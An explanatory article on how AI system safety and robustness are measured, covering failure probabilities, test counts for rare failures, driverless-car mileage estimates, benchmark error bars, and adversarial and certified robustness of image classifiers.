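# Measuring how safe and robust an AI system is, and how often and when it fails

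## What does it mean to measure the safety of an AI system?

Measuring the safety of an AI system means finding out how often it breaks the requirements people have set for it, under what conditions, and with how much harm. Developers want these figures before they release a product, and regulators want them before they allow it onto a road or into a hospital. The systems range from driverless cars and aircraft warning equipment to language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. Most of the vocabulary is older than these systems and comes from the engineering of dependable machines and computers. AI researchers have borrowed it unevenly, so the same word can mean different things in different papers.

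Safety has no single agreed definition. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, sorts participants' definitions into three groups. Some participants consider a system safe if it never enters a forbidden state, such as a drone hitting the ceiling. Others want it to withstand deliberate attack, and others want the people around it to understand what it will do and where its limits are. Engineers who need a number usually start with the narrower concept of a single failure.

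### Failures and properties

A failure is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement on the system's behaviour. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures from the faults and errors that lead to them. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a programming mistake, and an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs only when an error affects the system's external behaviour, and many errors never do.

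Anyone who counts failures must first define what the system includes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft with a camera that detects No Entry signs during taxiing. A neural network judges each image, and a later step confirms a sign only if the network detects one in enough of 12 successive images. If the network misses the sign in one image, the network has failed, but the alert often still works. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) makes the general point that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, so measuring the model alone cannot establish it.

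Avižienis and colleagues also allow that a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification is wrong. Testing against that specification will not reveal the error.

A property is a requirement written so precisely that anyone can check a single run against it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) gives the example that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Its other example is that a car shall not collide with pedestrians. Whether a collision happens depends on the pedestrians as well as the car, so a test has to include the street and the people on it. Testing a system in realistic or simulated conditions of use is called validation.

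Properties are harder to write for software agents, because no threshold such as a distance in feet separates good conduct from bad. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the definition of failure should cover how an agent reached its result. Under this definition, an agent that breaches privacy on the way to a correct answer has failed, while one that notices a gap in its evidence and hands the case to a human has succeeded.

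### The failure probability

For example, a network might process each video frame from a car and output a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that a pedestrian is in view. The car brakes when the confidence is above 0.5. We consider only frames that contain a pedestrian, and the property is that the car brakes.

Now define a score, s(x) = 0.5 − (confidence on frame x). On a clear frame with confidence 0.90 the score is −0.40, and the property holds comfortably. At confidence 0.52 the score is −0.02: the car still brakes, but only just. At 0.30 the score is +0.20, and the car drives on. A score of zero or more means a failure, and a score a little below zero means a near miss. The failure probability is then

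P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx

Here x is a single frame, s(x) is its score, and X is a frame picked at random from the input distribution p, which describes how often each kind of frame occurs where the car drives. 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 if the frame leads to a failure and 0 if it does not, so the integral adds up the failing frames, each weighted by how common it is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed this quantity as a measure for neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), and it is still in use. Some authors flip the sign so that a higher score is safer. For instance, Corso and colleagues mention the closest distance between two vehicles as a natural score.

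A failure probability means very little without its input distribution, because it depends as much on how often each condition occurs as on the network. Suppose the detector misses 1 pedestrian frame in 10,000 by day, 1 in 1,000 at dusk and 1 in 50 on rainy nights. If those conditions make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the frames, the failure probability is 0.00009 + 0.00008 + 0.0004 = 0.00057, or about 1 frame in 1,750. If a night-time taxi service uses the same network and its shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability rises to 0.00435, or about 1 frame in 230.

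A trained network that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same frame every time, as Pai notes, so the only randomness in the formula comes from which frames turn up. Language models usually add a second source of randomness because they pick their words partly at random, so they can fail on a prompt they handled well a minute earlier. X then has to include that randomness too.

### Whether, how often and where

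People who ask whether a system is safe may want to know whether it can fail, how often it fails, or in which situations. An average score doesn't show any of these. Suppose only 1,000 pedestrian frames exist, 900 by day and 100 by night, all equally likely. Detector A reports a confidence of 0.90 on every frame. Detectors B and C each report 0.94 on 950 frames and 0.14 on the other 50, but their low scores fall on different frames.

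| | Average confidence | Does any failure exist? | Failure probability | Where the failures lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | No | 0 | Nowhere |
| Detector B | 0.90 | Yes | 5% | 50 night frames |
| Detector C | 0.90 | Yes | 5% | 45 day frames, 5 night frames |

The average of s is −0.40 in every row, but A never fails, while B misses half of all pedestrians at night. B and C also have the same failure probability, but if a delivery firm drove only in daylight, B would miss no pedestrians and C would miss one in 20.

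Corso and colleagues distinguish methods that search for any failure, which they call falsification, from methods that search for the most likely failure and methods that estimate the probability of failure. Webb and colleagues argue that showing that failures exist doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether to deploy a network that recognises objects in front of a car, because some input will almost certainly fool it. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling* (2024), searches for failures also tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

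*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method built to estimate the failure probability can do all three jobs, since it finds failures and learns how likely they are along the way. That seems right as long as there are failures to find. If sampling finds none, we can conclude only that failures are probably rare. Showing that none exist requires a proof that covers every input in a stated set, which is what formal verification aims to provide.

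### Chance and adversaries

The formula above describes failures that happen by chance, and the weights p(x) are how often conditions such as glare, rain and odd clothing occur. An attacker chooses the input, so the weights drop out of the calculation. The attack can succeed if the largest value of s, over all the changes the attacker is able to make, is zero or more. A failure on one frame in a trillion therefore matters a great deal when someone can search for that frame, although it hardly matters when inputs arise by chance.

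*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks separately against random noise of at most 0.03 per pixel value and against AutoAttack, a standard suite of automated attacks. The networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection. They had the same design but were trained differently: one on ordinary photographs, one on photographs with random noise added, and one on photographs that an attack program had altered to mislead it.

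| Training | Correct on unchanged photos | Still correct under random noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| Photos with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Photos altered by attack | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

A network can withstand more than 99% of random disturbances and still misclassify every photograph that an attacker alters. Training on noise gave no protection against attacks, but training on attacks also improved robustness to noise.

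The noise column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly before noise was added, whereas the attack column covers all photographs. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough accuracy under noise for all photographs. With mild noise and no attack, the ordinary network is more accurate, at about 93% against 84% for the attack-trained one. The attack-trained network does better when the noise is four times as strong, at roughly 80% against 45%.

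Training a network to do better on one measure can also make it do worse on the other. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) introduces a training method that gives less weight to the most extreme attacks. On the same photographs, the method raised the share of predictions that stayed correct under strong noise from 77.03% to 80.62% compared with standard attack training, but it lowered accuracy under one common attack from 45.80% to 32.53%.

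Zhao ties worst-case measures to security, and probabilities to safety and reliability. This division works for a car but is less clean for a chatbot, because thousands of users may try to get around its rules, and once somebody posts a trick that works, ordinary users copy it. The attack then becomes part of the input distribution. The attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that succeed, still depends on who is trying and how hard. A better attack would lower the 46.34%, and the test doesn't establish a lower bound.

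### Robustness, reliability, metrics and benchmarks

Robustness is how well a system keeps meeting its requirements when inputs or conditions change. The noise and attack figures above both measure it. Reliability also takes time into account. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, adopts the international definition of a reliable item as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each trip, and the trips are independent, its chance of failing at least once in 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

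It is a strong assumption that failures are independent. Successive video frames of the same pedestrian look nearly alike, so a network that misses the pedestrian in one frame will often miss them in the next. Pan and colleagues cite a similar finding that agents running on the same underlying model tend to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail. They also insist that a reliability claim state what counts as a failure, the conditions of use, and the evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid when the model or its tools change.

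In the older engineering vocabulary, reliability and safety are different. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. A car that fails to start every second morning is unreliable, but it is safe while it sits in the driveway. Zhao treats the two as the same for safety-critical systems, arguing that any failure in them can become dangerous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead makes safety a part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability, and uses "safety" to mean how severe the consequences of failures are. Readers who compare figures across papers have to check how each paper defines the terms.

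A metric, such as the failure probability, is a rule that turns results into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. For the benchmark PRBench, Zhang and colleagues put together seven collections of images, trained 229 networks on them, applied several metrics to each network, and published a ranking. The choice of metric can change the result even when the network, photographs and noise are the same. Under mild noise, the ordinary network in the table above keeps 97.64% of its correct predictions on average, but only 89.82% of the photographs it classifies correctly are still classified correctly under at least 99% of the random disturbances. A benchmark's tasks may also differ from what a system meets in use, which is one of several flaws that matter most for language models.

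### Risk and severity

All failures have counted equally so far, but they differ in severity, which is how much harm they do. Severity depends more on the setting than on the system's output. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but a danger in the home of someone who needs care. Scale also matters, since a fleet of cars that share a bad decision rule does more harm than one bad driver.

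The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is (European Commission, *Article 3*). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it in much the same way. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its severity and add up the results, which gives the expected harm. Neither definition requires multiplication, however.

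Suppose one driverless car stops needlessly on 1 trip in 100, at a cost of $50 in delay and scrapes. A second car never does this, but it kills someone on 1 trip in 10 million, a loss that an analyst values at $5 million. The first car fails 100,000 times as often, but the expected harm is 50 cents per trip for both. Comparing failure rates would therefore make the second car look far safer, and comparing expected harm would make the two look equally safe, but many people would reject both conclusions.

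Part of the problem is that the $5 million figure is a moral judgment, not a measurement. Aviation regulators avoid needing such a figure by sorting effects into severity classes and setting a maximum frequency for each, with lower limits for more severe classes. Another remedy is to measure the worst outcomes directly. Zhao lists several such measures for robustness, including conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst cases. Over the worst one in a million trips, the average harm is $50 for the first car and $500,000 for the second.

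But calculating that figure requires knowing that the fatal failure exists and how often it happens. In a trial of a million trips, the first car would make about 10,000 needless stops, while the second would have about a 90% chance of finishing without an incident.

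## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

If a car makes a million trips without a death, that supports only the claim that fewer than about 3 trips in a million are fatal. A car that kills someone on 1 trip in a million would pass the same trial more than a third of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p. Suppose also that the tests are independent draws from the input distribution, so one result doesn't change the chances on the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

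(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and the bottom is very close to −p when p is small, so

n ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For p = 1% the exact answer is 299, so 300 independent tests without a failure support "below 1%" at 95% confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million such tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, because the 3 rises to 4.6.

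The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that a system that passes has a failure rate below the bound. If a laboratory runs 300 tests on each of 1,000 systems, of which 990 fail on 1% of inputs and 10 never fail, about 49 of the 990 will pass by luck. All 10 of the others will pass too, so most of the systems that pass will be ones that fail on 1% of inputs.

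### When some tests fail

If a system fails 3 tests in 1,000, the best single estimate of p is 0.3%. The exact 95% interval runs from the lowest p at which 3 or more failures would still occur 2.5% of the time to the highest p at which 3 or fewer would. The upper end solves

Σ C(1000, i) p^i (1 − p)^(1000 − i) = 0.025, summing over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(1000, i) is the number of ways to place i failures among 1,000 tests. The interval is 0.06% to 0.87%, so the true rate could plausibly be 1 in 1,600 or 1 in 115. A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% there, which lowers it to 0.77%.

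The same equation helps in planning a test. A tester who wants to support the claim that a system's failure rate is below 1% can require zero failures or allow a few. Requiring zero takes fewer tests, but it rejects more systems whose true failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for "below 1%" | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
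|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting, because adding tests after each failure until the numbers look right raises the true error rate above 5%.

### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths in a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test, the number of miles without a death needed to match human drivers at 95% confidence is

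n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance.

This is also the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock solved two harder versions, and repeated all three calculations for injuries and crashes.

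| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

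The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. A count of x deaths typically varies by about √x, so a 20% margin at 95% confidence requires 1.96/√x = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and a car ten times as safe a 74% chance. A regulator who required this test would therefore reject many cars that would save lives.

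The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. With 2,000 cars, a developer could cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But driving that far would expose the public to the cars, and crash records from cars in service arrive too late to inform the first decision to release them. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish the cars' death rate before release, and they call for other methods, including simulation. They also point out that the death rate for human drivers changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

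### Correlated tests

Test writers often produce many items from one template, such as ten prompts that request the same scam letter addressed to different banks. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the ten results provide less information than ten unrelated tests would.

Suppose 1,000 items come from 100 templates, with 10 items each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent items by a factor of

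1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 1,000 items carry about as much information as 180 independent ones (1,000 / 5.5). As a rough guide, a run with no failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1.6%, rather than below 0.3%. Writing more items per template hardly helps, since even 1,000 items per template, or 100,000 in total, would carry only about as much information as 200 independent ones.

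A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the effect on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error (the usual measure of how far a score is likely to stray by chance) 3.05 times as large as the simple formula gave. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If every passage had the same number of questions, that would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between results on the same passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%, so testers have to measure the correlation rather than assume a standard value.

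Physical systems have a similar problem, because their failures cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several causes. A car can enter conditions that it handles badly and stay in them for a while, or one mistake can corrupt the software's internal state and lead to more. Successes cluster too, so a thousand failure-free miles on one dry motorway may reveal little more than the first hundred.

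### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation does not use what the assessor knew before testing began. Engineers may have checked the emergency braking separately, or have years of experience with similar designs. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing, and then update the prior with the test results.

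Choosing the prior is difficult because, when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, and nobody can justify an entire curve. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. According to Salako and Zhao, Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with some failures and applied it to the RAND problem.

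1. The assessor states partial beliefs. In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car already meets an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which is 100 times better than human drivers. The assessor is also certain that the rate can't be below one death per 10^15 miles, since even a perfect driving system can suffer a burst tyre.
2. The method considers every prior that fits these beliefs. There are infinitely many, because the assessor hasn't spread the 90% over particular rates below the goal or the other 10% over particular rates above it.
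3. It picks the prior that gives the least confidence after the test. For a clean run, this prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because that is where a good car is least likely to have a clean run. It puts the 10% just above the human rate, because that is where an unacceptable car is most likely to have one.
4. It updates this prior with the test results.

Write g for the goal and h for the human rate, both as probabilities of a death per mile. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is at least

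0.9(1 − g)^n / [0.9(1 − g)^n + 0.1(1 − h)^n]

Setting this to 0.95 gives n = ln(19/9) / (h − g), or about 69 million miles. This is a quarter of the RAND figure, though the two kinds of 95% confidence mean different things. With a prior confidence of 10% in the goal, the method requires 476 million miles, which is more than the RAND figure. It requires about 273 million miles at 50% prior confidence, and none at 95%.

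So the method saves testing only when the assessor already thinks it more likely than not that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The figure of 69 million miles assumes the assessor is already 90% confident of this, which is a much stronger claim than the one the test is meant to support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car, and from how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. That seems reasonable for a nuclear shutdown system with many predecessors, but it is harder to defend for a new kind of driving software. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the car drives, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below it.

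With one death and the same 90% confidence, the method's general formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the floor of one death per 10^15 miles, because a car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. With a floor of one death per 10^12 miles, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. No road test could measure either floor, so an assessor who uses the method after a failure should report how much the requirement depends on the choice of floor.

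### Missing details, updates and new cities

A "conservative" estimate is the most pessimistic answer consistent with the stated beliefs and the recorded data, but poor records can still make it too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The study compares an assessor whose log records which kind of failure occurred with one whose log records only that a failure occurred.

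With no failures, the detail missing from the poorer log made no difference. After one failure, the assessor with the poorer log could regain 95% confidence through further clean operation, but the assessor with the better log sometimes never could. This happened when the assessor had assumed a minimum total failure rate but no minimum for each kind of failure, which left open the possibility that the monitor met its goal by never raising false alarms. In the worst case, all of the assessor's belief that the monitor met its goal depended on that possibility, so one false alarm ruled it out permanently. When the assessor assumed a separate minimum for each kind, they could regain confidence, but it could take about 1,000 times as many clean decisions as calculated from the poorer log.

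The study's remedy for a log that lacks detail is to calculate the answer for every possible split between the kinds of failure and use the lowest. The experiment covers only one kind of missing detail, and its failure rates are per decision and are not converted to miles or accidents.

Salako and Muhammad also found that if the assessor allows even a small chance that test outcomes are correlated rather than independent, confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run starts to look like evidence that the monitor has met only easy conditions. A million more tests of the same kind would then be less useful than a smaller number in different weather or traffic.

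Software updates pose a similar problem, because the old version drove the old miles. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose first version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it matched human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count towards the same claim for the new version. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million further miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The first version needed fewer because the assessor started with 90% confidence that it met the goal, whereas the assessor's only belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

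This is awkward for developers, who often change the software because a test revealed a failure. They can't delete the failure from the record and keep the successes.

### Error bars on language-model scores

Language model scores are often published without a margin of error. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A model that scores 85% on the 164 questions in the coding test HumanEval has an interval of roughly 79.5% to 90.5%.

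Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better, because both may score poorly on the same hard questions. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the models' scores on each question. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison.

Asking each question several times also helps, because language models choose their words partly at random. But ten answers to one question form a cluster, like ten items from one template, so the tester should average them before calculating the standard error. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends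 on which questions were chosen. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

Official guidance has begun to cover these points. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST released, for public comment, a draft on running and reporting automated benchmark tests (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In February it published a more technical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report* (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits the wider population but gives too wide an interval for the fixed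 set, where the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This model often narrowed the intervals further but required more assumptions.

A developer making a claim about safety in use needs the figure for the wider population, and even that figure applies only to questions similar to those in the test.

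The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (July 2026), recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalents. It also advises running several trials per question and calculating in advance how many questions are needed.

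The guidance deals mainly with tests of what models can do, where scores are rarely close to 0% or 100%. For rare failures, the standard error is a poor measure of uncertainty. With 3 failures in 1,000 tests, it gives an interval from −0.04% to 0.64%, although no rate can be negative and the exact upper limit is 0.87%. Kalra and Paddock use this kind of approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures. If a chatbot gives no harmful answers to 200 independent test prompts, the standard error is zero, but by the exact calculation the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

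## How is robustness to changed inputs measured?

Robustness measures describe how a system performs when its inputs differ from those in an ordinary test, for example because an attacker alters a photograph or a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers have developed these measures most fully for image classifiers, where the size of a change is easy to express as a number. For a software agent, the change might be a rephrased instruction, which has no obvious size.

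### The smallest change that causes an error

One measure is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the system classifies differently. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this the minimum adversarial distortion. For a classifier f and an input x,

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size under a chosen norm, a rule for combining the changes to individual values into one number. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, while the maximum norm is the largest change to any single value.

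For a linear classifier we can work out the distance by hand. Suppose an input has two values and its class depends on whether w·x + b is positive or negative, with w = (3, 4) and b = 0. At x = (1, 1) the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. The class changes where the sum reaches zero, and the Euclidean distance to that line is

|w·x + b| / √(3² + 4²) = 7 / 5 = 1.4

The nearest point on the line under the Euclidean norm is (0.16, −0.12). Under the maximum norm, changing each value by at most t can lower the sum by up to 3t + 4t = 7t, so the sum first reaches zero at t = 1, at the point (0, 0). The same input is therefore 1.4 from an error under the Euclidean norm and 1 under the maximum norm.

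The two norms differ far more for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and a common test allows each to change by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. If every value changes by that much, the Euclidean size of the change is about 1.74. The usual Euclidean test on these photographs allows only 0.5, so a network's scores on the two tests are not comparable.

### Robust accuracy and its limits

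The smallest change that causes a misclassification varies between photographs, so researchers usually fix a maximum change, ε, and report robust accuracy. This is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and after any change no larger than ε. Nobody can try every change on a large network, so in practice tests give an upper or lower limit on this share.

Attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly under every change up to ε. An attack algorithm searches for a change that causes an error. Finding one proves that the input is not robust, but the algorithm can miss such changes, so accuracy under attack may overstate robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that no change up to ε alters the classification of a given input. It can come from an exhaustive analysis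 of the network or from a looser argument that takes less computation. An input without a certificate may still be robust, so certified accuracy may understate robust accuracy.

Suppose a network still classifies 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly under attack, and 600 of them have certificates. Its true robust accuracy on these photographs is between 60% and 70%, because the status of the 100 that survived the attack but have no certificate is unknown. A better attack could lower the 70%, and a better proof method could raise the 60%. For the wider population of photographs, each limit also has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way.

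Better attacks often lower the upper limit. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn. Three use the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes affect the output most, and the fourth needs only the network's outputs. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced a public ranking of robust image classifiers, reports that in a large study AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy for almost every defence than the original publications had reported.

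*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for networks under both AutoAttack and an older gradient attack that takes 100 steps. The networks classified the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Eleven of the networks were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack. The choice of attack also changed which of two networks scored higher. The first led by 48.4% to 46.0% under the older attack, but the second led by 43.1% to 42.4% under AutoAttack, a difference of only seven photographs.

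A tester can tighten the limit by running several attacks and counting a photograph as correct only if the system still classifies it correctly under every attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such a combined figure alongside the AutoAttack result, and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation. AutoAttack is a fixed set of programs, so a developer can tune a defence to it, deliberately or not. The RobustBench website therefore also accepts results from attacks that researchers design for a particular defence.

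### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that comes with certificates. The new classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Earlier work proposed the technique with looser guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee possible without further knowledge of the original classifier.

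Suppose the original network gives the most common answer on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half, and the noise on each value has standard deviation σ. Then no change with a Euclidean size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

The proof assumes the worst network consistent with p. Changing the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which lowers p the most when the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. The share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is below R. The linear classifier above has this kind of boundary. With σ = 1, it gives the same answer on 91.9% of noisy copies of (1, 1), so R is Φ⁻¹(0.919) = 1.4, which matches the distance we calculated directly.

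For a neural network, testers have to estimate p from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 920 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer. The lower 95% confidence bound on p is about 0.904, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.305, or about 0.65. If all 1,000 copies received the same answer, the bound would be 0.997 and the radius 1.37. Raising the radius to 2.0 would take 100,000 copies, all receiving the same answer. Because p is an estimate, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance. Reducing that chance or extending the radius takes more runs of the network.

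Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| Certified Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius. More noise extends the radius but also destroys detail the network needs, so accuracy on unchanged photographs falls.

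A change of size 1.0 could alter a single pixel by the full 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph alters each value by only a third of a step, whereas attack tests on ImageNet usually allow four steps on every value. An attack score from such a test and the 49% in the table therefore can't serve as the upper and lower limits on the same quantity.

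### CLEVER and the trouble with estimated bounds

Weng and colleagues designed the CLEVER score to be independent of any attack and to work on networks too large for the proof methods of the time. It estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. The margin is the network's output for its chosen class minus its output for a rival class. If the margin is m and can't fall by more than L per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than m/L can reduce it to zero. For the linear classifier above, m is 7 and L is 5 everywhere, so the bound is again 1.4.

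In a neural network the slope varies from point to point, and the bound is valid only if L is the steepest slope anywhere nearby. CLEVER estimates L by sampling:

1. It picks 1,024 random points around the photograph and records the steepest slope among them.
2. It repeats this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve for extreme values that has an upper end point, to the maxima.
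4. It uses the end point as L and divides the margin by it.

A true lower bound can't be larger than the distance at which an attack has already succeeded, but many of the CLEVER scores in Weng and colleagues' results are. On Inception-v3, the score was larger than the attack distance for 25% of photographs when the attack targeted the least likely class, and for 15% when it targeted the second most likely class. On two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the gaps on Inception-v3 as fairly small. But on a small CIFAR-10 network, with the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.599, while the attack needed an average change of only 0.262.

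*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a more extreme case, in which a step added in front of a fragile network rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. This barely affects what the network does, but its output is now flat almost everywhere, with jumps between levels. The sampled slopes are all zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust when it is as easy to fool as before. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and the user gets no warning when the estimate is wrong.

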